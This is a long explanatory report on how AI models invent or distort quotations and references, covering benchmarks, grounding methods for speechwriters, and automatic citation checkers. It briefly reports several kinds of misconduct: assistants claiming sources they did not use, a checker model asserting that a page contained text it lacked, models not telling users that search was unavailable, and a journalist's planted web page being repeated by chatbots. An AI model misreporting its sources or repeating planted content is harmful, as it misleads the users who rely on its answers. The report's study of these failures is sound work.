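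Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Because the rate is measured only over the questions a model fails to answer correctly, their wrong answers make up at most about 4% of all questions. But they probably answer no more than about two thirds of the questions correctly, while Fable answers 79%. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would reach 64 by answering about 65% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, but it is a tiny model, so the low rate is unlikely to come from broad knowledge.

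GPT-6 Astra led the first version of the test with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Astra wasn't among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which got 65% right, so it got at most about 21% wrong. The best score in the November 2025 paper was 4.8, so models have become far more reliable at this kind of question in about a year. Memorising the published questions doesn't explain their scores, because the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models.

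These figures are harder to apply to speeches. The answers are short, typically a name, date or number, and the question writers avoided asking for publication details such as page numbers, except in fields like law where specific provisions matter. The test therefore doesn't measure how accurately models quote or cite sources. It also encourages models to abstain, whereas a speechwriter who asks for a critic's best line on theatre subsidies encourages them to answer. On the other hand, the speechwriter may have search switched on. A model working from memory is probably worse at recalling a little-known person's exact words than a date, but this is an inference.

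### What the developers report

Anthropic also tests how well its models answer factual questions from memory. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes three sets of questions, one of which Anthropic staff wrote to be difficult. The models had no web search, and the main score was again correct answers minus incorrect ones.

Newer models don't always invent less. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on such questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Opus 5, stated an answer confidently although it was unsure.

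OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday use, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI counted how often a new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of this test whether the models could search.

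OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in general. The test also uses conversations in which earlier models failed, which may make a new model look somewhat better by comparison. And users can report only the errors they notice, so somebody who believed a plausible false quotation from a regional critic would not have reported it.

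In another test in the card, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally require search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't tell the user this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. The models ran without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in OpenAI's own products, so ordinary users of either model should see it less often.

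### Counting invented references

In an early study by Walters and Wilder, which Niimi cites, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that don't exist. Both models are long out of date.

GPT-4.1 invented 17 of 100 references in Niimi's own test, with search switched off, nearly the same rate as GPT-4. With a sample this small, the true rate for similar requests could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 26%, so the two results don't show whether GPT-4.1 was better or worse than GPT-4. Niimi looked for each title in Google Scholar, so a real paper missing from that index would have counted as invented.

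The definition matters even more than the sample size. Also counting the 68 references with some details wrong would give an error rate of 85% for the same list. Neither figure covers unsupported citations, because Niimi asked for a list of papers, not for claims based on them.

Audits of finished documents include text that people wrote without AI, and they miss invented references that an author or editor removed in time. Niimi also cites an examination of all papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology, in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 accepted papers contained at least one hallucinated reference, and the number was rising quickly. This is a small percentage of the thousands of papers these conferences publish, but the authors and reviewers were specialists in the technology that produces such errors. Searching for works that don't exist also misses real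 papers cited for claims they don't contain.

Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, found a much higher share among papers that had not yet passed review. She told Nature that she rejected 25% of about 100 papers submitted in a single January because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to compare the references with published bibliographies. A real reference should closely match other papers' lists, so an unusual or partial match is suspicious. This method could miss a false reference that other authors have already copied, and it could flag a real work that few people have cited. Her figure covers only one journal in one month, but publishers told Nature that they were seeing more fabricated and inaccurate references, which suggests that her experience isn't unique.

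The largest count in politics comes from Australia. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) reports that an investigation by The Guardian found at least 39 documents submitted to parliamentarians that either misdescribed research or cited invented references.

The 39 documents are a minimum count, not a rate. Parliamentary committees receive many submissions. Downie (2026), in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*, notes that a single Senate inquiry into climate misinformation drew on 247. Some of those also contained fake content generated by AI. Neither finding shows that a committee relied on a false source.

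None of these audits can reveal how often a model invents references, because too many other things affect the count. If one ignores references that people invent unaided, the relation is roughly:

share of documents with an invented reference = share drafted with AI × chance that an AI draft contains one × chance that nobody removes it

Suppose 30% of documents are drafted with AI, 20% of those drafts contain an invented reference, and 40% of the drafts with invented references are released uncorrected. Then 2.4% of all documents will contain an invented reference. The result is the same if only 10% of documents are drafted with AI but 60% of those drafts contain an invented reference, with 40% of these again released uncorrected. An auditor who sees only the finished documents can't distinguish the two cases, even though an AI draft is three times as likely to contain an invented reference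 in the second.

These counts include no comparable audit of quotations. The closest is Menno van den Bos's review of Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter, which found fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts (28%). Van den Bos reviewed the newsletter because he already suspected Vandermeersch, so the rate can't be generalized to other newsletters.

### From one claim to a whole document

If each of 20 quotations in a speech has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is

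1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

With 40 quotations it is about 55%. For a 95% chance that all 20 are genuine, the chance of each being false can be at most about 0.26%, or 1 in 390.

This calculation assumes that one false quotation doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be false. In practice, errors probably cluster. A model might find sources for one request and write from memory for the next, or a speech might quote several people the model knows little about. In Niimi's test, references on some computing topics were noticeably more accurate than those on others, though each topic had only five references.

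Clustering changes how many speeches contain false quotations, but not the average number per speech. With a 2% error rate, a speech with twenty quotations contains 0.4 false ones on average. Suppose the writer requests the quotations in four batches of five, and each batch has a 2% chance of being entirely false and is otherwise sound. The chance that the speech contains a false quotation falls to about 8%, but a speech that does contain one will have at least five. With the most clustering possible, all twenty quotations would be false in 2% of speeches, and the rest would have no false quotations. If no speech had more than one false quotation, 40% of speeches would have one. The 33% expected if errors are independent is therefore close to the highest possible share.

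OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, gives error rates for both claims and whole answers on real ChatGPT requests with web access. The models are old, but the relation between the two rates is still useful.

| Model | False claims, of all claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with at least one major false claim |
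|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 7.2 | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 22.0% |

The GPT-5 figures imply that an average answer contains about 7.5 claims, 0.34 of them false. If the errors were independent and every answer had the average number of claims, about 29% of answers would contain at least one false claim. For o3, the same calculation gives about 70%. OpenAI's figures for whole answers are much lower, mainly because they count only major errors. They may also be lower because false claims cluster in the same answers, but the size of that effect can't be determined from these figures.

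The choice of measure also affects how large the improvement looks. From o3 to GPT-5, the share of false claims fell by about 65%, while the share of answers with a major false claim fell by about 78%.

An average error rate can also hide which speeches are at risk. Suppose half of all speeches quote only famous lines, which the model always gets right, and the other half quote obscure people, with a 4% error rate per quotation. The average is still 2%. If each speech has 20 quotations, about 56% of the speeches that quote obscure people contain a false one and none of the others do, which makes about 28% of all speeches. A speechwriter who wants 20 lines from regional theatre critics should plan for a risk of about 56%.

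## How far does giving the model real sources help?

Copying a quotation is easier for a model than recalling one, so supplying the sources is an obvious remedy for invented quotations. How much this helps depends on who chooses the source and who copies the words. In a large 2025 test, journalists found serious quotation errors in 12% of the AI assistants' answers that contained quotations, even though the assistants could search the web. If software copies the words from the source, the model cannot invent or alter them, but the quotation may still be unfair or the source may be false.

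### Five ways to supply sources

Grounding means making a model write from supplied text instead of from what it learned in training. The loosest form is web search, which adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. This doesn't guarantee that a sentence will match the page linked beside it, and if the model writes the link itself, the page may not exist.

An organisation can also limit the search to documents it trusts, such as an archive of parliamentary transcripts. Typically, software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that roughly represents its subject. It does the same with the user's request and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. Limiting the search keeps out web pages the organisation hasn't checked, but a passage on the right subject can still come from the wrong speaker or year. The model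 also receives only the passage, without the pages around it.

Pasting whole documents into the prompt removes the search step, but the model still retypes every quotation and can get a word wrong.

Citation features link each sentence of an answer to a passage. For example, Anthropic offers software developers one that returns references to exact characters in the supplied documents (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, *Cited but Not Verified*, 2026). A reader can go straight to the passage but still has to judge whether it supports the sentence.

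In the strictest design, the model selects exact extracts from the documents before it writes a draft around them, reversing the usual order. Software can copy the extracts into the draft, so the model never types a quotation. This is the only one of the five designs that can guarantee a quotation's wording.

### What happens when assistants quote the news?

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the block for the test. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the answers.

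The report, published in February 2025, says that 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article. That figure is eight faulty quotations divided by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations. An answer can contain several quotations, so the share of faulty quotations was probably lower. Not all eight were invented. Perplexity used a real police quotation about the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley, but it came from a BBC article that Perplexity hadn't cited. In another answer, Perplexity altered a statement by the family of the late singer Liam Payne, changing his "funny" soul to a "loving" one.

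The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC repeated the exercise on a larger scale in May and June 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of the same four assistants. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. The published figures imply about 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity together. As in the BBC's calculation, these are percentages of answers, not of individual quotations.

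The journalists found several of the faults described in the first section. When the BBC asked why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity invented a quotation from a city council spokesperson and changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited had correctly attributed those words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

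ChatGPT also quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the mistake probably came from those reports. If so, ChatGPT turned a reporter's paraphrase into a quotation, as Peter Vandermeersch did with his AI summaries.

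The journalists told each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some of Gemini's errors. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, often using a phrase such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only in how it worded its answers. A speechwriter who types "use only real sources" could get the same result.

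These assistants are now old. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions, so newer versions may well be better. There doesn't seem to be a 2026 repeat that counts quotations. In a broader test that year, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

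### Six transcripts and no retyping

Suppose the speechwriter working on arts funding now has six transcripts of parliamentary hearings. The regional theatre critic gave evidence at one of them. The following procedure keeps the model from typing any quotation:

1. Software numbers every sentence in the transcripts and stores the speaker's name with it. "Some of our subsidised theatres have lost a little of their nerve" becomes sentence 212 of transcript 3.
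2. The model reads the transcripts and returns a numbered list of extracts. For each one it gives only a location, such as transcript 3, sentence 212.
3. Software looks up each location and copies the sentence and the speaker's name into the list. It rejects any location that doesn't exist.
4. The speechwriter reads the list and deletes the extracts she doesn't want.
5. The model drafts the speech and writes a label, such as EXTRACT-1, wherever a quotation should go.
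6. Software replaces each label with the stored words and removes any other quotation.

Alternatively, the model can type the quotation and software can compare it with the source. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that keeps a quotation only if it has at least two words and eight characters and occurs as one unbroken stretch of text in the cited passage. The code ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks. It blocks any assertion left without a valid quotation, and no model can override these rules.

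Requiring an unbroken stretch of text would have stopped the edit described earlier, which removed "a little of" from the critic's sentence. It would also reject some legitimate quotations, such as one shortened with an ellipsis or translated from Swedish, and somebody would have to approve those by hand.

| Fault | What the six-step procedure does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | Removes any quotation without an extract | The transcript may itself contain invented words |
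| Altered quotation | Copies the sentence exactly | The person who typed the transcript may have misheard |
| Misattribution | Copies the speaker's name from the transcript | The speaker may have been reading out somebody else's words |
| Fabricated reference | Allows extracts from the six transcripts only | The draft may mention a non-existent report outside quotation marks |
| Unsupported citation | Nothing | The sentence that introduces the extract may exaggerate it |

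The quotation rule also doesn't cover paraphrases. If the draft says, without quotation marks, that the critic considers subsidised theatre finished, the software will leave the sentence in.

### When the exact words mislead

A quotation can match its source word for word and still reverse its meaning. Suppose the critic had told the hearing, "I don't believe that subsidised theatre has lost its nerve." The last six words are an unbroken stretch of the transcript, so they would pass the comparison. The six-step procedure would keep "I don't believe" because it copies whole sentences. But if she had said, "Subsidised theatre has lost its nerve. At least, that was my view before this season," copying only the first sentence would still misrepresent her. Showing the speechwriter the sentences on either side of each extract would make this easier to spot.

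*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how often extracts lose necessary context. It tested three open-source research systems in which some AI agents search the web and take notes, and another assembles a report with citations. Two of the systems, AI-Q and MS-Agent, also pass along snippets copied word for word from web pages. The researchers had a model judge whether the full page supported each snippet. It judged that 3.8% of AI-Q's snippets and 6.4% of MS-Agent's had lost important context.

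Notes in the agents' own words often did much worse than snippets. In AI-Q, 62% of the sentences that summarised search results contained a mistake, as did 71% of those in the notes written from these summaries. The comparison is not quite fair, because a note could also fail by leaving out a citation. Combining several documents, rather than rewording alone, seems to cause much of the trouble, since less than 1% of the sentences in MS-Agent's summaries of single documents were faulty. The samples were small (110 to 200 sentences for each of these agents), and the method's verdicts matched human ones on 76% of 50 sentences.

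Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and replaced the researchers' notes with the original snippets. Citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources support, rose by 5%, and the quality of the reports didn't fall. The gain was probably small because the orchestrator still wrote the final text and could add claims of its own, even with better notes. In AI-Q it had introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports, and about 31% of its errors were hallucinations.

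Exact copying also doesn't protect against errors in the source. If one of the six transcripts were of Ebba Busch's speech at Almedalen, it would contain the sentence about men's power that she attributed to Elina Pahnke. The model could select that sentence, and the software would copy it perfectly and record its location. The transcript is good evidence that Busch spoke those words, but not that Pahnke wrote them. A sensible rule is to treat an extract as proof only of what its own speaker said. If the speaker quotes somebody else, the speechwriter also needs the original source.

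### Does the source support the sentence beside it?

A speech also has to explain what its quotations show, and even an exact quotation may not support the explanation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with medical claims that models had to back with quotations from sources. For claims with at least one exact quotation, another model judged whether the quotations supported the claim.

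| Model | Supported, strict standard | Supported, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 99.5% |

The large gap between the standards suggests that most of the weaker claims were related to their quotations but went beyond what the quotations supported. Length mattered for two of the three models. GPT-5.4-mini met the strict standard with 77% of its claims under 25 words, but with only about half of its longer ones. GPT-5-mini was about as reliable with long claims as with short ones. A speechwriter can reduce the risk by introducing a quotation briefly, for instance with "one critic told the committee", without saying what it proves.

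Support is harder to judge in long research reports. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program opened each link, and another model judged whether the page supported the claim it was cited for. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject. But the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who clicks a link and glances at the headline would miss most of these errors.

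When the models were allowed more tool calls, such as web searches, their sources supported a smaller share of their claims. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% with a limit of two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The study attributes this to information overload. Another possibility is that reports based on more research make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

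The scoring probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program treated it as the source for every preceding uncited sentence, although the model may have meant it only for the last one. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain. Other tests give very different figures, so a user can't apply a single rate to every research tool. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions one test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

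Short answers seem to be more reliable. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the AI summaries Google showed for trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these claims did not appear on any cited page, but a cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims.

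The true share could be as low as about 5.3%, because the researchers did not read cited social media and video pages, which may have supported some of the claims. Live information such as weather forecasts also changed before they could save the pages.

The unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same summaries. The summaries averaged about 13 claims each. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of summaries of that length would be fully supported, but 42% of all the summaries were. Varying lengths could explain part of the difference. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the summaries represented them.

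Many statements have no source that a reader can check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 24,060 statements in Google's summaries on medical questions and could score only 12,175 against a cited page. The rest had no citation, or some or all of their cited pages were unavailable and any readable ones didn't support them. One summary advised a user to keep a child awake, though none of its cited pages contained this instruction.

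The study also gives a reason not to take automatic scores too literally. In 16 of the 19 cases where its scoring software and the human coders disagreed, the coders thought the source supported the statement, but the software marked it as unsupported.

### Searches that fail before the writing starts

#### The model doesn't search

A chatbot that can search may still answer from its training data, so a link in its answer doesn't prove that it used the page. In May 2025 ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April. It cited Wikipedia's article about Yle, which didn't contain the claim. The answer seems to have come from training, with an unrelated link attached, though nobody can confirm that from the answer alone.

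#### The search finds the wrong passage

When the BBC asked about the debate over Scottish independence in December 2024, Copilot relied on a live news page from 2022. It reported that Nicola Sturgeon, who was no longer first minister, had "recently" launched a campaign for a referendum. Its summary of the page was accurate, but the page was out of date. A Sturgeon quotation copied exactly from the page would have been out of date too, so each extract needs a date as well as a location. An answer in the EBU study similarly described a bird flu vaccine trial from a 2006 article as still under way.

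#### The model mixes in other material

In an answer about shoplifting, Copilot cited BBC articles for details about plain-clothes officers and arrests in Bath that the articles didn't contain. Some of the details appear in a post on a local police force's website, which Copilot didn't cite. It may have found the post during its search or learned the information in training. The details may well be true, but readers couldn't confirm them from the cited articles.

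Pasting in the right documents solves the first two problems but not the third, because the model's parameters still influence every sentence it writes. In the six-transcript example, the software protects the quotations but not the text between them.

### Can somebody plant a false source?

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily a false web page can get into chatbots' answers. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes writing a page on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, in which he ranked himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. After he added that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed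 to take it more seriously for a while.

Like Google's false claim about bees, a false quotation from a planted page would match its source and pass every mechanical comparison. Germain's trick probably worked so well because no other page ranked journalists by hot-dog eating. Likewise, for many quotations from little-known people, hardly any other page will cover what the person said.

Chatbots do better with false stories that other people have already examined. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. Researchers asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading one about each story. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false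 stories about three quarters of the time.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots didn't challenge the falsehood at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. With ordinary search engines, the relevant links on the first page offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. Web access can therefore help a model correct a user's mistake, though it can also introduce a new one.

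Other tests are less encouraging. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, which let the tools answer questions they would previously have declined. The tools also changed in other ways that year, so search may not be the only cause.

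Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 tools on ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims more often in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%). These tests used different claims from NPR's and counted failures differently, so the results don't show whether chatbots have improved since 2025.

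One error in the NPR test is especially relevant to quotations. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine, so the chatbot had a source for the story, but a forged one. Searching Le Point's own archive would have been a better check than finding any number of pages that repeated its name.

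Corrections help models reject false stories. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had. But fact-checkers are unlikely to examine a remark attributed to a regional theatre critic. The speechwriter can avoid most of the risk by getting her transcripts from the parliament itself, but if she finds a line through an open web search, she needs to trace it to the newspaper or recording where it first appeared.

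## What can automatic checks catch, and what do they miss?

Suppose a speech contains 40 quotations, 2 of them false, and the speechwriter runs a program that catches 90% of false quotations and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. On average it flags 1.8 false quotations (90% of 2) and 1.9 genuine ones (5% of 38), so about half of its warnings are wrong. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one false quotation gets through is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. But the misses may well be related, for instance because both quotations come from the same unreliable website. In the extreme case, where the program catches either both or neither, the chance of a miss falls to 10%, but every miss lets both false quotations through.

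Few existing programs do this well on both counts. The most dependable ones check only narrow facts, such as whether a link opens or whether certain words appear on a page.

### Looking up the reference

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which deals with student dissertations, recommends a cheap order of work:

1. Open the link or the DOI.
2. Compare the title and author of whatever opens with those in the draft.
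3. Look for the same details in several indexes, such as PubMed and Google Scholar.

A reference that fails any step goes to a person for review. The program shouldn't reject it outright, because indexes have gaps and an odd format can make a real work hard to find.

Checking only whether a DOI works misses most false references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 references, some genuine and some with one of 14 kinds of error, mostly made by altering real references. A program that ran only this check caught 22% of the false ones. More than half of the genuine references had no DOI, and an invented paper can carry a working DOI that belongs to something else.

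Language models caught more false references, but many also flagged a large share of genuine ones. The last column below is calculated for a collection in which 2% of the references are false, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for academic conferences.

| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged | Warnings that are right, if 2% of references are false |
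|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with searches | 99% | 4% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 raised so many false alarms because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover a different part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from one of them. A better rule is to flag a reference only when every database lacks it or when a database contradicts its details. Similarly, the combination in the last row uses a rule-based program to settle the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to the language model. However, Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside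 the test, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

Models also tend to flag genuine papers as fake if they were published after the models' training ended. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate on genuine references rose from 41% to 76% when the papers were recent. Rewording the instructions could change a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. These errors matter because each one amounts to a false accusation against a named author. ICLR, a leading AI conference, ran an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false positives.

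Outside academic publishing, a failed search is even weaker evidence of fabrication, because no index covers every regional newspaper, committee hearing and radio interview. A checker therefore needs a verdict between "real" and "fabricated". *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a checker that searches two databases and can return "unresolved". When people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, they agreed with 97% of the "existing" ones, 88% of the "fabricated" ones and 43% of the "unresolved" ones.

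Checkers also differ in what they count as fabricated. According to Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, GPTZero found only 5 accurate citations among the 45 in KPMG's withdrawn report, but 28 of the others were garbled versions of real sources. *CiteCheck* (2026) separates exact matches, references with minor errors, and invented references. Someone correcting a draft needs this distinction to know which references to repair and which to remove, probably along with the claims they supported.

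### Searching the source for the words

Once someone has the source, software can check whether it contains the quotation word for word. The software needs rules for harmless differences, and *Verifiable by Construction* gives a full set. Under these rules, the program looks for the quotation as an unbroken stretch of text, ignoring capitalization, footnote markers and differences in spacing and punctuation style.

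If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program splits it there and checks that the pieces occur in the source in the same order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer ones remain. This is too lenient for a speech. Suppose the critic wrote "Subsidised theatre has lost its nerve" and the draft quotes "Subsidised theatre has … not … lost its nerve". The program would ignore "not" and pass a quotation that reverses her meaning. It also sets no limit on how far apart the pieces may be, so a quotation could join the start of one argument to the end of another. It would be safer to have a person check every quotation that contains an ellipsis.

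*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for comparing research papers, uses a looser test that accepts partial matches, in which only 60% of the tokens need to agree. This is reasonable for finding the passage a model was drawing on, but it can't confirm that the quotation is word for word. The test would probably accept "Some of our subsidised theatres have lost their nerve", which keeps 9 of the critic's 12 words but drops the "a little of" that made her remark mild.

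A program that searches for a quotation can treat "subsidised" and "subsidized" as the same word, provided it shows the user the difference. If the quotation is translated, the program can only search for the original sentence, and someone who reads both languages has to judge the translation.

Quotations from current large models usually pass a verbatim match when the model is given the source and told to copy from it exactly. In the medical test in *Verifiable by Construction*, all 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 and all 682 from Gemini 3.8 Flash passed, but only 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), results varied widely among six models answering 67 veterinary questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied 93% of its excerpts exactly, while Mistral Small 4 copied 42%. The check takes almost no effort to run, so there is little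 reason to skip it even for a model that nearly always passes.

### Checking claim by claim

A quotation can match its source and still not support the claim it is attached to. Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation to 98% of its medical claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. When another model searched the passages Opus had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85%. So a claim that fails this kind of check often needs a better quotation rather than deletion.

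FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) established the usual procedure for longer texts. A language model splits the draft into single claims, the system looks for evidence on each one, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it. Take the sentence "The critic told the culture committee that theatres had lost their nerve because of cuts to their grants." It contains at least four claims:

- She spoke to the committee.
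- She said that theatres had lost their nerve.
- The government had cut their grants.
- She blamed the cuts.

The last is the easiest to overlook, and it may be the one the model added.

Claims that the splitting step leaves out are never checked. Kartáč and colleagues cite research in which FActScore produced redundant, incomplete and hallucinated claims from medical texts, while a later tool, VeriScore, often omitted claims. The procedure is also slow, because one sentence can produce dozens of claims that each need several searches.

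VetScore adds a rating from 1 to 5 for how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong, and raises that rating to the power 2.426. An unsupported claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1. A speechwriter could likewise weight an invented quotation from a living person more heavily than a wrong founding date. But people don't fully agree on these judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the veterinary experts' agreement was 0.62 on whether an excerpt supported a claim and 0.47 on potential harm.

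The final judgement is difficult for models as well. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from American legal documents, changed either the case or only the page number, and tested 14 model configurations on them. The models caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in lawyers' briefs. They also wrongly flagged 4–44% of the correct citations in the opinions. Some altered citations may have remained valid by chance, since legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84–88% of the time.

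An AI checker can defend an invented quotation by inventing another, so any text it quotes in its explanation also needs a verbatim match in the source. In roughly two thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed, it claimed in its explanation that the page contained text that wasn't there. For example, one citation for a legal principle about reading statements in context pointed to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and asserted that the page "explicitly says" something like that principle.

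Most of the wrong-page citations included a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A plain text search would have caught those errors, which is a strong argument for running one first and using a language model for what remains.

Verma also told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. In court opinions, this raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also flagged more correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's catch rate rose from 59% to 78%, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 52% even after the change, but its false alarm rate stayed at about 5%. With the stricter instructions, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort caught 73% and wrongly flagged 19.5%. At those rates, it would catch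 one or both of the false quotations in the 40-quotation speech and flag about seven genuine ones. Newer models may do better, but Verma found that a more capable model wasn't always a better checker.

### Does the model give the same answer twice?

Sometimes there is no source to compare with. Researchers have tried to detect inventions from the model alone, on the theory that a model that is guessing will guess differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced the best-known method:

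1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the temperature above zero.
2. Have a second model group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Compute each group's share of the answers, p(k).
4. Compute the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p(k) × ln p(k).

Suppose the speechwriter asks ten times where the critic's sentence appeared. If five answers name one newspaper, three a second and two a third, the entropy H is about 1.03. *HalluScan* (2026) divides this by the highest possible value, here ln 10, to get a score of 0.45. The score would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 1 if they all differed. The two-answer check in the Nature paper by Kalai and colleagues is a simpler version of this.

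Grouping by meaning suits facts better than quotations. If the model invents ten differently worded sentences that all say theatre has become timid, the method may put them in one group and measure no uncertainty. Changes in wording are the warning sign for a quotation, so a checker should compare the words as well. This follows from how the method works, but none of these studies tested it on quotations.

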